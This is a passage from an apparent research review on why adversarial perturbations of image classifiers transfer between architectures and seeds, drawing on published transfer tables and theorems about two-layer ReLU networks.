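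A second ensemble, made up of other architectures such as DenseNets and vision transformers, would separate more of the components. Each perturbation would then have one score from copies of the attacked architecture and one from the other architectures. Low scores on both would point to training noise, while a high score on only the first would point to the architecture. High scores on both would be consistent with features of the data, but also with a geometric arrangement that all the networks share. Each ensemble would need its own denominator, and the two should have the same number of members, so that a difference in confidence or averaging isn't mistaken for an effect of architecture.

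Even then, networks trained on class labels might share weaknesses caused by training on labels. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred well between a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-v3 that were all trained on labels. The examples transferred poorly between networks trained in different ways, such as on labels and by contrastive learning, even when both networks were ResNet-50s. In an ensemble that varied only in architecture, the part of an attack that exploits these shared weaknesses would appear to depend on the data, so the ensemble would also need members that learned their features without labels.

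## Comparisons across architectures

Separating the effects of architecture and data requires changing the architecture while the data stay the same.

### Transfer between convolutional networks

Wu and colleagues attacked pretrained ImageNet networks from three convolutional families: VGG (a plain stack of layers), ResNet (which adds connections that skip layers) and DenseNet. They used 5,000 images that every network classified correctly. Each attack took five sign steps with an L-infinity budget of 15 brightness levels. The table gives the share of perturbed images that each target misclassified.

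| Attacked network | ResNet18 | ResNet101 | VGG13 | VGG16 | DenseNet121 | DenseNet161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | – | 43.4% | 58.0% | 51.7% | 49.2% | 35.8% |
| ResNet101 | 57.2% | – | 41.6% | 40.0% | 46.9% | 43.2% |
| VGG13 | 26.8% | 10.8% | – | 90.7% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| VGG16 | 26.1% | 11.1% | 91.1% | – | 16.8% | 13.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 63.8% | 50.7% | 58.7% | 57.8% | – | 73.6% |
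| DenseNet161 | 56.3% | 54.6% | 56.0% | 55.9% | 78.5% | – |

Perturbations made for either VGG network fool the other about 91% of the time, far more often than perturbations made for any other network do. Architecture family only roughly predicts how well perturbations transfer, though, since DenseNet121's perturbations fool ResNet18 more often than ResNet101's do.

Extra attack steps improve transfer within the VGG family but reduce transfer to other architectures. Going from one step to five raises transfer from VGG13 to VGG16 from 58.8% to 90.7%, but lowers transfer to DenseNet121 from 19.1% to 15.9%. Earlier work by He and colleagues found that more steps didn't make perturbations more specific to one seed. For VGG, at least, the extra steps seem to fit details specific to the architecture.

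Transfer also depends on direction. DenseNet121's perturbations fool VGG13 on 58.7% of images, while VGG13's fool DenseNet121 on only 15.9%. (The paper's text gives 19.1% for the second figure, which is the one-step rate.) Wu and colleagues conclude that transfer can't be explained only by different networks having similar decision boundaries, which was a popular explanation. Similarity is mutual, so on its own it would predict equal transfer in both directions.

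A first-order calculation shows what else could matter. Suppose the attack moves an image a distance $\varepsilon$ along A's gradient, and B is roughly linear nearby, with its boundary at a distance $d_B$. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients, the perturbation fools B when

$$\varepsilon\cos\theta \ge d_B.$$

The angle is the same in both directions, but the distances to the boundaries can differ. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\cos\theta = 0.2$, a perturbation made on either network moves the image 0.2 towards the other's boundary. If those boundaries are 0.15 and 0.3 away, the attack fools only the network with the closer boundary. VGG13 may well have a close boundary, since each of the four networks outside its family fools it on at least 41.6% of images.

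The attacked network matters too. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, use a lower bound on the probability that a perturbation made for $F$ fools both $F$ and $G$:

$$\Pr \ \ge\ \frac{(1-\alpha)\big(1-\varepsilon\sqrt{2-2S}\big)-(\gamma_F+\gamma_G)}{\varepsilon-c_G}.$$

Here $S$ is the smallest cosine similarity between the two gradients on any input, and $\gamma_F$ and $\gamma_G$ are the networks' error rates on unaltered inputs. These terms enter the bound symmetrically, but exchanging the networks still changes it, because the attack fools $F$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$ and $c_G$ depends on the target's losses, gradient size and curvature. The bound is useful mainly as a list of relevant factors. A budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to 1.74. At that length the bound guarantees nothing unless $S$ exceeds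 about 0.83, and the gradients of different networks are usually much less aligned than that.

### Decision regions across seeds and architectures

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, compared decision boundaries directly. They took three CIFAR-10 training images, laid a plane through them and classified 2,500 points on it. Their reproducibility score is the share of points to which two networks give the same label, averaged over 500 such planes. These are the scores for copies of the same architecture after training with stochastic gradient descent:

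| Architecture | Agreement between copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.7% | 95.3% |
| VGG-19 | 80.9% | 93.1% |
| Vision transformer | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| MLP-Mixer | 66.5% | 82.0% |

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses *self-attention*, which lets every patch exchange information with every other. MLP-Mixer also works on patches, but mixes them with fully connected layers. A convolutional layer combines neighbouring pixels with a small filter.

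Most of the layout stays the same from seed to seed. Convolutional networks also have similar regions to one another, with or without skip connections. Fully connected networks, the vision transformer and MLP-Mixer differ from the convolutional networks and from each other. Accuracy may explain some of the difference, because the small transformer, trained from scratch, misclassified a quarter of the test images. It can't explain all of it, since MLP-Mixer was more accurate than the transformer but less reproducible.

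These planes provide little information about adversarial directions. Each passes through three images that are far apart compared with a perturbation budget, and the steepest direction at each image is almost perpendicular to the plane. This may be why convolutional networks can have such similar regions on CIFAR-10 while, on ImageNet, VGG13's perturbations fool ResNet101 only 10.8% of the time.

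*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) examines adversarial directions in MNIST networks trained with five seeds. The length of the adversarial perturbation, and therefore the distance to the boundary, varied more between images for one seed than between seeds for one image. An image can be equally far from the boundary in two networks and still have its nearest boundary in a different direction in each.

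### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) measured how well adversarial examples transfer among vision transformers, conventional ResNets and Big Transfer (BiT) models. BiT models are also convolutional but, like the transformers, are first trained on a much larger image collection. For each pair of networks, they used 1,000 images that both classified correctly and reported the most successful of three attacks. The L-infinity budget was 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.062 on ImageNet, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The averages below are calculated from their pairwise figures and exclude one hybrid model and transfers between copies of the same model.

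| Attacked network → target | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer → transformer | 73% | 59% |
| BiT → BiT | 64% | 26% |
| ResNet → ResNet | 85% | 88% |
| Transformer → BiT | 50% | 33% |
| BiT → transformer | 11% | 10% |
| Transformer → ResNet | 16% | 37% |
| ResNet → transformer | 7% | 24% |
| BiT → ResNet | 8% | 18% |
| ResNet → BiT | 17% | 40% |

Mahmood and colleagues conclude that perturbations transfer poorly between transformers, ResNets and BiT models. The difference between attention and convolution can't be the only reason, because transfer is also poor between ResNets and BiT models, which are both convolutional. On CIFAR-10, perturbations made on transformers fool BiT models three times as often as perturbations made on ResNets do. Shared pretraining could explain this, but it should also help perturbations made on BiT models fool transformers, and those succeed only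 11% of the time.

BiT models may be poor networks for computing perturbations. A one-step attack on CIFAR-10 left the larger BiT model with 85.2% accuracy and ResNet-56 with 23.0%, although PGD reduced both to zero. The BiT model's gradient at the original image evidently predicts its loss poorly a short distance away. A perturbation computed from such an irregular loss is likely to fit details that other networks lack.

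The ResNets provide a cleaner comparison. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-56's perturbations fool a separately trained ResNet-56 on 85.9% of images and ResNet-164 on 87.2%, so they transfer just as well to a network about three times as deep. Separate copies of the transformers and BiT models fool each other on 90% to 100% of images, but these copies probably began from the same pretrained weights, which would remove much of the training noise.

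Even input resolution affects how well adversarial examples transfer between models. On ImageNet, the transfer rate between two versions of one transformer, one taking 224-pixel images and the other 512-pixel images, was 64.5% in one direction and 43.4% in the other. The rate between the 224-pixel version and a smaller transformer was about 90%.

Recent measurements find the same gap between convolutional networks and transformers. In the benchmark from *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a plain iterative attack on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 fooled VGG-16 on 36.5% of images and the standard vision transformer on 7.5%. Other targets fell in between, with little difference between the convolutional network Inception-v3 (17.7%) and the transformer Swin (15.7%). *NAT* (2025), which attacks individual neurons, reports average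 transfer rates of 84.0% to 16 convolutional networks, 53.6% to 18 hybrids and 25.0% to seven transformers. Hybrids contain both kinds of layer, so their intermediate rate suggests that the layers themselves matter.

Adversarial perturbations can transfer very well between transformers. On medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found that perturbations made for one transformer fooled others 91.1% to 93.4% of the time. Between convolutional networks, the rate was 72% to 82.4%, depending on which of the two was the source.

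*On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021) examines whether weak features or a weak attack caused the poor transfer from transformers to other networks that earlier studies reported. Its own attack treats every block of a transformer as a separate classifier and targets them all together, and the resulting perturbations transfer much better. The benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues also suggests that the choice of attack explains much of the poor transfer. Perturbations made on the standard vision transformer with ATT, a method designed for transformers, fooled VGG-16 on 79.7% of images, compared with 81.6% for Swin and 68.3% for PiT, which are both transformers. For perturbations made on ResNet-50, replacing the plain attack with GRA raised transfer to the vision transformer from 7.5% to 46.3%. A low transfer rate under one attack therefore doesn't show that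 two architectures have few adversarial directions in common, because the attack may have failed to find them.

### Directions an architecture favours before training

Transfer rates show that architecture matters, but not how it affects the adversarial direction. Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, studied this with artificial datasets in which two classes, $y=\pm1$, differ along a single direction $v$:

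$$x = \epsilon\, y\, v + w,$$

where $w$ is random noise orthogonal to $v$. Whatever the choice of $v$, a linear classifier that points along it separates the classes perfectly. Yet several standard convolutional networks learned the task easily for some directions and had great difficulty with others. The data were equally easy each time, so the preference must come from the network and its training.

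The paper defines an architecture's *neural anisotropy directions* as the input directions in order of this preference. It estimates them before any training by drawing many sets of random initial weights $\theta$, computing the gradient of the output $f_\theta$ with respect to the input for each, and finding the eigenvectors of

$$G = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\nabla_x f_\theta(x)\,\nabla_x f_\theta(x)^{\top}\big].$$

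On average, randomly initialised networks of this design are sensitive to changes along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Averaging over initialisations removes the effect of any particular seed.

A simple linear model shows why sensitivity before training affects what the network learns. Let $f(x)=\theta\cdot Ax$, where the architecture fixes $A$ (it might average neighbouring pixels) and training adjusts $\theta$. The input gradient is $A^{\top}\theta$. If the initial weights are independent with unit variance, then $G=A^{\top}A$. A gradient-descent step on an example with label $y$ changes $\theta$ in proportion to $yAx$, so the input gradient changes in proportion to

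$$A^{\top}A\,(yx) = G\,(yx).$$

The network therefore learns a pattern along an eigenvector at a rate proportional to the corresponding eigenvalue. If $A$ reduces a fine checkerboard to a tenth of its strength, the checkerboard's eigenvalue is 0.01, and the network learns it a hundred times more slowly than a pattern that $A$ leaves unchanged. If both patterns predict the label, the network comes to rely mainly on the one it learns faster, and attacks will tend to change that one.

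In this model, the data's contribution to the input gradient is multiplied by the architecture's, not added to it as in the three-part hypothesis. If two architectures with matrices $G_1$ and $G_2$ learn from the same data, their gradients differ because each architecture amplifies different patterns in those data, and neither gradient contains a part that comes from the architecture alone. The component that He and colleagues call architecture-dependent could then consist of real patterns that one architecture uses more than the others do.

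Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues report that the anisotropy directions describe the features that convolutional networks use to tell CIFAR-10 classes apart. It is plausible that these directions also determine adversarial directions, since attacks follow the trained network's gradient, but the result doesn't establish this. Training can change that gradient a great deal, and the linear model covers only the start of training.

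### Local filters and high frequencies

Caro and colleagues (2020) propose a more specific bias in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*. Any image is a sum of waves, and the high-frequency waves alternate over a few pixels. Adversarial perturbations of convolutional networks often contain a lot of high-frequency detail, which Caro and colleagues attribute to the networks' small filters.

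Their argument uses the uncertainty principle for Fourier transforms, by which a signal can't be confined to both a few positions and a few frequencies. For a row of $n$ pixels, if a filter is non-zero at $N_s$ positions and its Fourier transform is non-zero at $N_f$ frequencies, then

$$N_s N_f \ge n.$$

A three-pixel filter on a row of 32 pixels must respond to at least 11 of the 32 frequencies, while a filter that spans the whole row can respond to just one.

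This shows only that small filters respond to many frequencies, not that they respond more strongly to high ones. But photographs have most of their power at low frequencies, so a filter that responds about equally to all frequencies is much more sensitive to fine detail than the contents of photographs would suggest. An attacker can add that detail with only a small change to the image. The argument is weaker for deep networks, because stacked layers act together over a wider area. Ten layers of three-pixel filters, for example, span 21 pixels. Experiments are needed to determine whether the bias survives in a deep network.

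Caro and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear networks and found that larger filters, or transformers in place of convolutions, substantially reduced the high-frequency bias but did not reduce overall vulnerability to attack. This evidence suggests that local convolution affects which perturbation an attack finds but isn't the reason networks are vulnerable.

The decomposition by He and colleagues would count this bias as data-dependent, because all four of their architectures use local filters.

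Studies disagree about whether transformers are harder to fool directly. Mahmood and colleagues found that strong attacks reduced every network's accuracy to zero. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, concluded from 1,000 ImageNet images that transformers and hybrids were more robust than convolutional networks. The choice of attack and perturbation budget could explain the disagreement, since a large enough budget hides any difference in robustness.

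### Inferring the architecture from a perturbation

If architectures favour different directions, a perturbation should carry information about the network that produced it. Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, trained a classifier to recover this information. They attacked 135 networks, one for each combination of five architecture types, three filter sizes, three activation functions and three levels of weight sparsity (the share of weights set to zero). Random guessing would identify the architecture 20% of the time and each of the other properties 33%.

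The classifier could infer these properties from new perturbations when the attack used the same settings as in the classifier's training data. Generalising to other attacks was harder, so some of what it learned must have been specific to how each attack shapes its perturbations.

A more serious difficulty for the question of architecture is that only one network was trained for each of the 135 combinations of properties (5 × 3 × 3 × 3). A classifier could learn to recognise individual networks and infer their properties from that, without finding anything common to an architecture. Ruling this out would require test perturbations from retrained copies of the networks that the classifier had never seen. Success would then be direct evidence of an architecture-dependent component, and any fall in accuracy would indicate how much the classifier had relied on training noise.

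### Slightly robust source networks

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon found a way to make perturbations that work across very different architectures. They computed targeted perturbations on ResNet50 networks adversarially trained with various L2 budgets, then counted how often other networks chose the target class. These are the results on ImageNet with their best-performing loss for networks without adversarial training and an attack budget of 16/255. CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions instead of class labels.

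| Training budget of the attacked ResNet50 | VGG16 | DenseNet121 | Vision transformer | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 40.0% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

A training budget of 0.1 increases transfer to the vision transformer more than eightfold, even though the attack's perturbations can be more than 200 times as long as that budget. Transfer to convolutional networks peaks near 0.1 and then falls, while transfer to transformers peaks at a higher training budget.

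Springer and colleagues infer that slightly robust networks rely on features that overlap with those of every non-robust network they tested, even though no single non-robust network overlaps substantially with all the others. Targeted transfer is good evidence for shared features because the second network has to give the same wrong answer. Springer and colleagues also changed images so that the attacked network's last hidden layer responded as it would to a different image. The corresponding layer in other networks changed in a similar way more often when the attacked network was slightly robust. They suggest that transfer declines at larger training budgets because the attacked network stops using non-robust features that ordinary networks depend on.

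Zhang, Hu and colleagues explain transfer differently, as the result of two competing effects. As the training budget grows, the loss becomes smoother, so the gradient stays accurate over a longer step. But the network's gradients also become less similar to those of ordinary networks. The researchers attribute this to training on perturbed images that lie away from the natural data, which changes the distribution the network learns from. Transfer peaks where the gain from smoothness no longer outweighs the drop in similarity.

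On the second account, attacks made on a slightly robust network can transfer better even though its gradients resemble other networks' gradients less, so better transfer needn't mean that the network uses more widely shared features of the data. A standard ResNet50 may rely on much the same features but have an irregular loss that keeps the attack from changing them cleanly. On either account, the success against CLIP shows that convolutional networks share some adversarial directions with transformers, even with a transformer that did not learn from ImageNet's labels.

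Adversarially trained sources also improve transfer across a wider range of architectures. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 architectures with a budget of two brightness levels. They then attacked four small networks and tested the perturbations on eight larger ones, using standard and adversarially trained versions of each. Switching from standard to adversarially trained sources reduced the accuracy of standard targets from 32.9% to 26.6%, and that of adversarially trained targets from 48.1% to 13.2%. Transfer also improved between convolutional networks and transformers.

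Awad and colleagues take the 13.2% as a sign that robust networks share a particular weakness. But these networks correctly classified only 50% to 72% of unaltered images, so their accuracy could not fall as far as that of standard networks. This problem affects comparisons between robust and standard targets, but not comparisons of source networks on the same targets.

### Accuracy, capacity and training recipe

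Families of networks usually differ in size and depth as well as in the kind of layer they use, so a difference in their adversarial perturbations may come from size or depth instead. Wu and colleagues attacked many ImageNet networks and tested the perturbations on VGG19, excluding other VGG networks as sources. The perturbations that fooled VGG19 most often came from accurate networks with relatively few weights. On MNIST, perturbations made for a classifier with no hidden layers fooled deeper networks about 63% of the time, but those made for a network with eight hidden layers fooled the others only about 30% of the time.

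The researchers expected accurate networks to be good sources because their boundaries should all approximate the true one, but results from Zhang, Hu and colleagues complicate this. They trained networks with four common techniques: mixing pairs of images, pasting part of one image into another, blanking out regions, and softening the labels. All four reduced gradient similarity and transfer, and transfer was worst from the versions with the best test accuracy. They suggest that the limited transfer from vision transformers may be due to their default training rather than to weak features or weak attacks.

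The optimiser also affects how closely retrained copies agree. Somepalli and colleagues found that agreement between copies of ResNet-18 rose from 79.8% with Adam, a common optimiser, to 83.7% with stochastic gradient descent and 87.2% when they added SAM. This supports the suspicion that SAM lowered the share of adversarial bugs partly by making retrained copies more alike. However, the score measures agreement on planes between images, so the effect on adversarial directions could be larger or smaller.

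Awad and colleagues describe their adversarial training as identical for all 36 architectures, but the appendix gives different recipes. They trained the convolutional networks with stochastic gradient descent, no added augmentation and early stopping. They trained the transformers with Adam and random crops for a fixed 300 epochs, because the convolutional recipe reduced the transformers' accuracy. This is a common problem, because a shared recipe may suit neither kind of network very well, while separate recipes mix the effect of architecture with that of training.

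He and colleagues largely avoided this problem by training four convolutional architectures in the same way. The gaps between convolutional networks and transformers are often much larger than those they found, but the pretrained models that Mahmood and colleagues compared also differed in training data and recipe. A fairer test would be to train both kinds from scratch on the same images with the same augmentation, stop them at equal accuracy, and include several seeds of each. Transfer between seeds of the same architecture would give a baseline for that architecture, and any further drop in transfer between architectures would be easier to attribute to their design.

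## Mathematical results on random initialisation and training data

Retraining experiments show that part of an adversarial direction changes with the seed, but they don't explain how chance gets into a network that has learned its task. Theory offers one clear route, through weights that training leaves at their random starting values. Other theorems describe networks in which the training data fix the direction, whatever the seed. Nearly all of these results concern networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. With $m$ hidden units, such a network computes

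$$N(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}u_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x),\qquad \sigma(z)=\max(0,z),$$

and the sign of $N(x)$ is the predicted class. In the version that Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, analyse, each output weight $u_i$ is $+1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$ at random and stays fixed. Training adjusts only the vectors $w_i$, whose $d$ entries start as independent Gaussian numbers with variance $1/d$.

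### Vulnerability before training

A network of this kind is easy to fool even before training. Suppose the input has length $\sqrt d$, which corresponds to pixel values of about 1. Each $w_i\cdot x$ is then Gaussian with variance 1, so about half of the units are active, and the output has a typical size of $\sqrt{1/2}\approx 0.71$. The gradient with respect to the input is the sum of $u_iw_i$ over the active units, and its typical length is also 0.71. A step of length 1 should therefore be enough to bring the output to zero, compared with an input length of about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

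That is only a first-order estimate, but *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that one gradient step of roughly this length does change the sign. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that the attack also works on deeper random fully connected networks.

These results involve no data, so any data-dependent component must come from training. It is less clear whether the random directions survive training. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) shows that vulnerability, at least, persists under lazy training, in which the weights stay close to their initial values, regardless of the training algorithm. In practical networks, the weights usually move much further.

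### Weights that training never changes

Melamed and colleagues identify a part of the initial randomness that survives however far the other weights move. They assume that all the data lie in a linear subspace $P$, which leaves $\ell$ of the $d$ input dimensions orthogonal to the data. With the logistic loss $L=\log(1+e^{-yN(x)})$, the gradient for one hidden unit on one training example is

$$\nabla_{w_i}L=-\frac{y\,u_i\,\mathbf 1[w_i\cdot x>0]}{1+e^{\,yN(x)}}\;x.$$

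Everything in front of $x$ is a single number, so each update to $w_i$ is a multiple of a training input and lies in $P$. Training therefore changes only $w_i^{P}$, the part of $w_i$ inside the subspace, and leaves the orthogonal part $w_i^{\perp}$ unchanged. The orthogonal part doesn't affect the loss on any input in $P$, including new test inputs, because $w_i^{\perp}\cdot x=0$ for all of them.

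These leftover weights start to matter when an attacker moves out of $P$. At an input $x_0$ in $P$, the part of the gradient orthogonal to the data is

$$\sum_{i\ \text{active}}u_i\,w_i^{\perp}.$$

The trained parts $w_i^{P}$ alone determine which units are active, and they are independent of the $w_i^{\perp}$, so the sum consists of independent random vectors. If a fraction $p$ of the units is active, the sum has expected squared length $p\ell/d$, and Melamed and colleagues prove that its length is at least $\sqrt{p\ell/(2d)}$ with probability at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$. When half the units are active and most dimensions are orthogonal to the data, the typical length is about 0.7, as in the untrained network. The number of hidden units cancels out, so a wider network is just as sensitive.

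The paper doesn't test transfer between seeds, but the leftover weights are independent across seeds, so perturbations along them should be purely noise-dependent and transfer poorly. In two retrained copies, these weights point in independent random directions in $\ell$ dimensions, with a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt\ell$ between them, which is 0.036 for $\ell=756$. A perturbation along one network's leftover direction would have to be about 27 times as long to have the same effect on the other, and half the time it would push that network towards the correct class.

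### A three-dimensional example

Let the data lie on the first axis, with $(1,0,0)$ labelled $+1$ and $(-1,0,0)$ labelled $-1$. Two hidden units are active at $(1,0,0)$. To keep the numbers simple, give them output weights of $+1$ and $-1$. Their weights start at

$$w_1=(0.5,\ 0.9,\ 0.8),\qquad w_2=(0.8,\ -0.9,\ -1.6).$$

The output is $0.5-0.8=-0.3$, which has the wrong sign. Training can change only the first coordinates. If it moves them to 1.1 and 0.2, the output becomes 0.9. Other units deal with the opposite class and stay inactive here.

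The input has to move a distance of 1 along the data axis, to the midpoint between the classes, before the label changes. The output's dependence on directions orthogonal to that axis is set by the difference between the two units' leftover weights, $(1.8,\ 2.4)$, which has length 3. Moving against this difference lowers the output from 0.9 by 3 per unit of distance, so the label changes after a distance of $0.9/3=0.3$. At a distance of 0.4, the input is $(1,-0.24,-0.32)$, the two units output 0.628 and 0.928, and the network's output is −0.3.

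Now suppose a network trained from another seed has the same first coordinates but leftover weights of $(1.4,-0.8)$ and $(-1.0,\ 1.0)$. On the same perturbed input, its units output 1.02 and 0.12, so the network's output is still 0.9. This network is just as vulnerable, but along $(2.4,-1.8)$, which is perpendicular to the first network's direction. The example uses an exact right angle for convenience, but with hundreds of spare dimensions, two random directions would almost always be nearly perpendicular.

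### From a large gradient to an adversarial perturbation

A large gradient doesn't guarantee that an adversarial example is nearby, since units can switch on or off along the way. To deal with this, Melamed and colleagues use a different direction. They add up $w_i^{\perp}$ over all units with negative output weights, active or not, and subtract the sum over all units with positive ones. If there are enough spare dimensions, moving along this vector raises the input to every negative unit and does not raise the input to any positive unit. A positive output must eventually change sign, provided that some negative units are already active. The length needed is at most

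$$8\sqrt2\;\frac{|N(x_0)|}{q}\sqrt{\frac d\ell},$$

where $q$ is the fraction of all units that are active at $x_0$ and oppose its current label.

This perturbation is the same for every input, apart from its sign and length. It is therefore *universal* for one network, even though chance determined its direction. So a perturbation can work on nearly every image without reflecting anything in the data or fooling a second network.

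The formal guarantee requires $\ell\ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$. Even if all 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image were orthogonal to the data, the guarantee would cover networks with at most eight hidden units. Melamed and colleagues describe this as a limitation of their proof technique. The bound on the length is also loose at practical sizes. They argue that training effectively stops once the output on the least confident examples reaches about $\log^2 d$, which is much smaller than $\sqrt d$ when $d$ is very large. But for CIFAR-10, $\log^2 d$ is about 64 and $\sqrt d$ is 55.

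Their experiments are more informative about practical sizes. They trained a three-layer network on MNIST digits projected onto 32 principal components, and another on random points from a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space. They then used PGD to attack 200 points with perturbations that were confined to the data subspace, confined to the directions orthogonal to it, or unrestricted. When the first layer started with smaller weights, the orthogonal and unrestricted attacks needed larger perturbations, but attacks within the data subspace were barely affected. The unrestricted attacks evidently exploited directions left over from initialisation.

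### Smaller initial weights and weight decay

The orthogonal part of the gradient is proportional to the standard deviation $\beta$ of the initial weights, and Melamed and colleagues bound it above by $\beta\sqrt{2p\ell}$. Reducing $\beta$ from the standard $1/\sqrt d$ to $1/(d\sqrt2)$ lowers this bound to $1/\sqrt d$. Changing an output of about 1 then takes a perturbation as long as the input. In the three-dimensional example, dividing the leftover weights by ten moves the boundary from 0.3 to 3.

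Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, has a similar effect. The leftover weights receive no other updates, so after $T$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ and decay $\lambda$,

$$w_i^{\perp}(T)=(1-\eta\lambda)^T\,w_i^{\perp}(0).$$

With $\eta=0.1$, $\lambda=0.0005$ and 39,000 steps (100 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128), they shrink to 14% of their initial size. Ordinary weight decay could therefore remove much of this vulnerability, although the theorem doesn't cover convolution or normalisation layers.

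Photographs don't lie exactly in a subspace either. Melamed and colleagues report that 216 principal components contain 95% of CIFAR-10's variance, but the data still vary slightly in the remaining 2,856 directions. In a linear model trained with squared loss and learning rate $\eta$, the initial weight along a principal component with variance $v$ decays as $e^{-\eta vt}$ after $t$ steps. When $\eta t=1{,}000$, almost nothing is left of it for $v=1$, while about 90% remains for $v=0.0001$. The weight in a direction with very little variance therefore depends mainly on its random initial value for a long time, and only gradually comes to depend on the data. If the data's slight variation in that direction predicts the label, the network eventually learns what Ilyas and colleagues would call a useful, non-robust feature.

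The theorem also implies that copies starting from identical weights should keep identical leftover directions, whatever the order of the data. Practical networks don't fit this prediction very well. Woerl and colleagues found that gradients still vary a great deal between copies with the same initial weights. If initialisation and the other sources of randomness contribute additively, their measurements imply that the initial weights account for only about an eighth of the variance between copies. This estimate is rough and concerns gradients of class scores, but it suggests that leftover weights explain a small part of the noise-dependent component. Most of that component would have to come from training amplifying small differences, which the theorem doesn't cover.

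### Directions set by the training inputs

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, study what happens if training continues until the loss approaches zero. They allow all the weights to change, add a bias $b_j$ to each hidden unit, and assume infinitely small training steps. Earlier theorems show that the weights $\theta$ then grow without limit, while their direction converges to a stationary point of the problem

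$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_iN(x_i)\ge1\ \text{for every training example.}$$

This is a search for the smallest weights that still classify every example with a margin of 1. At a stationary point, each hidden unit is a combination of training inputs,

$$w_j=u_j\sum_i\lambda_i\,y_i\,\sigma'_{ij}\,x_i,\qquad\lambda_i\ge0,$$

where $\sigma'_{ij}$ is 1 if unit $j$ is active on $x_i$ and 0 if it is inactive.

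The initial weights no longer appear in this expression. This is compatible with the previous theorem, because leftover weights of constant size become negligible as the others grow without limit. But reaching that point takes extremely long training. With fixed output weights, making the trained weights ten times larger raises a margin from 5 to 50, which lowers the loss on that example from about 0.007 to $2\times10^{-22}$. In their experiments, Vardi and colleagues repeatedly increased the learning rate to bring the loss below $10^{-30}$. Practical training stops far earlier, when the leftover weights can still matter.

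Their main theorem assumes that the $n$ training inputs all have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly orthogonal to one another. In the limit, a multiple of the single vector

$$z=\sum_i y_ix_i$$

changes the label of every training example when subtracted from the positive ones or added to the negative ones. If the classes are reasonably balanced, the required length is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. The same direction works for every width and every initialisation. Yet there are networks that classify the same data correctly and can withstand perturbations of order $\sqrt d$.

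Their simple example shows why training misses the robust solution. Take $d=100$ and 100 training inputs, each with the value 10 in its own coordinate and zero elsewhere. Half are labelled positive and half negative. A robust network can have one hidden unit per input, with a weight of 0.2 on that coordinate and a bias of −1. A second network has weights of 0.1 and no bias. Both output exactly +1 on the positive inputs and −1 on the negative ones, but the second has smaller weights, so it is the better solution to the margin problem.

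Adding 0.4 to each of the 50 coordinates that belong to negative inputs perturbs a positive input by a length of 2.8. In the second network, each of the 50 negative units then contributes −0.04, and the output falls from 1 to −1. In the robust network, those units stay off because $0.2\times0.4-1$ is negative, and no perturbation shorter than 5 changes the label. The second network is vulnerable because many small contributions add up, much as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation.

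The theorem accounts for a data-dependent component only in the sense that networks trained on the same examples share it. In their experiments, Vardi and colleagues drew inputs at random from a sphere and labelled them at random, so no pattern could predict the labels of new inputs. A fresh training sample would produce a different $z$. Such perturbations would look data-dependent in a transfer test but fail the learning test of Ilyas and colleagues, as might the shared memorised errors in Nakkiran's black and white squares.

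The proof also holds only for a limited number of training examples. For exactly orthogonal inputs with as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, the limit is 1,024, and photographs are far from orthogonal. The experiments used far more examples than the proof allows, up to $n=d^{1.5}$. A single perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt d$ still changed the label of every example near the margin, and these examples made up at least 92% of the training set. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

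### From training inputs to clusters

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, prove a similar result for new inputs. Their data form $k$ clusters with nearly orthogonal centres $\mu_j$ of length $\sqrt d$, and every input in a cluster has the same label $y_j$. A trained network in the same long-training limit classifies new inputs accurately, but a perturbation along

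$$u=\sum_{j=1}^{k}y_j\mu_j$$

with a length of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ changes almost all of its predictions. The earlier theorem is the special case in which each cluster shrinks to a point.

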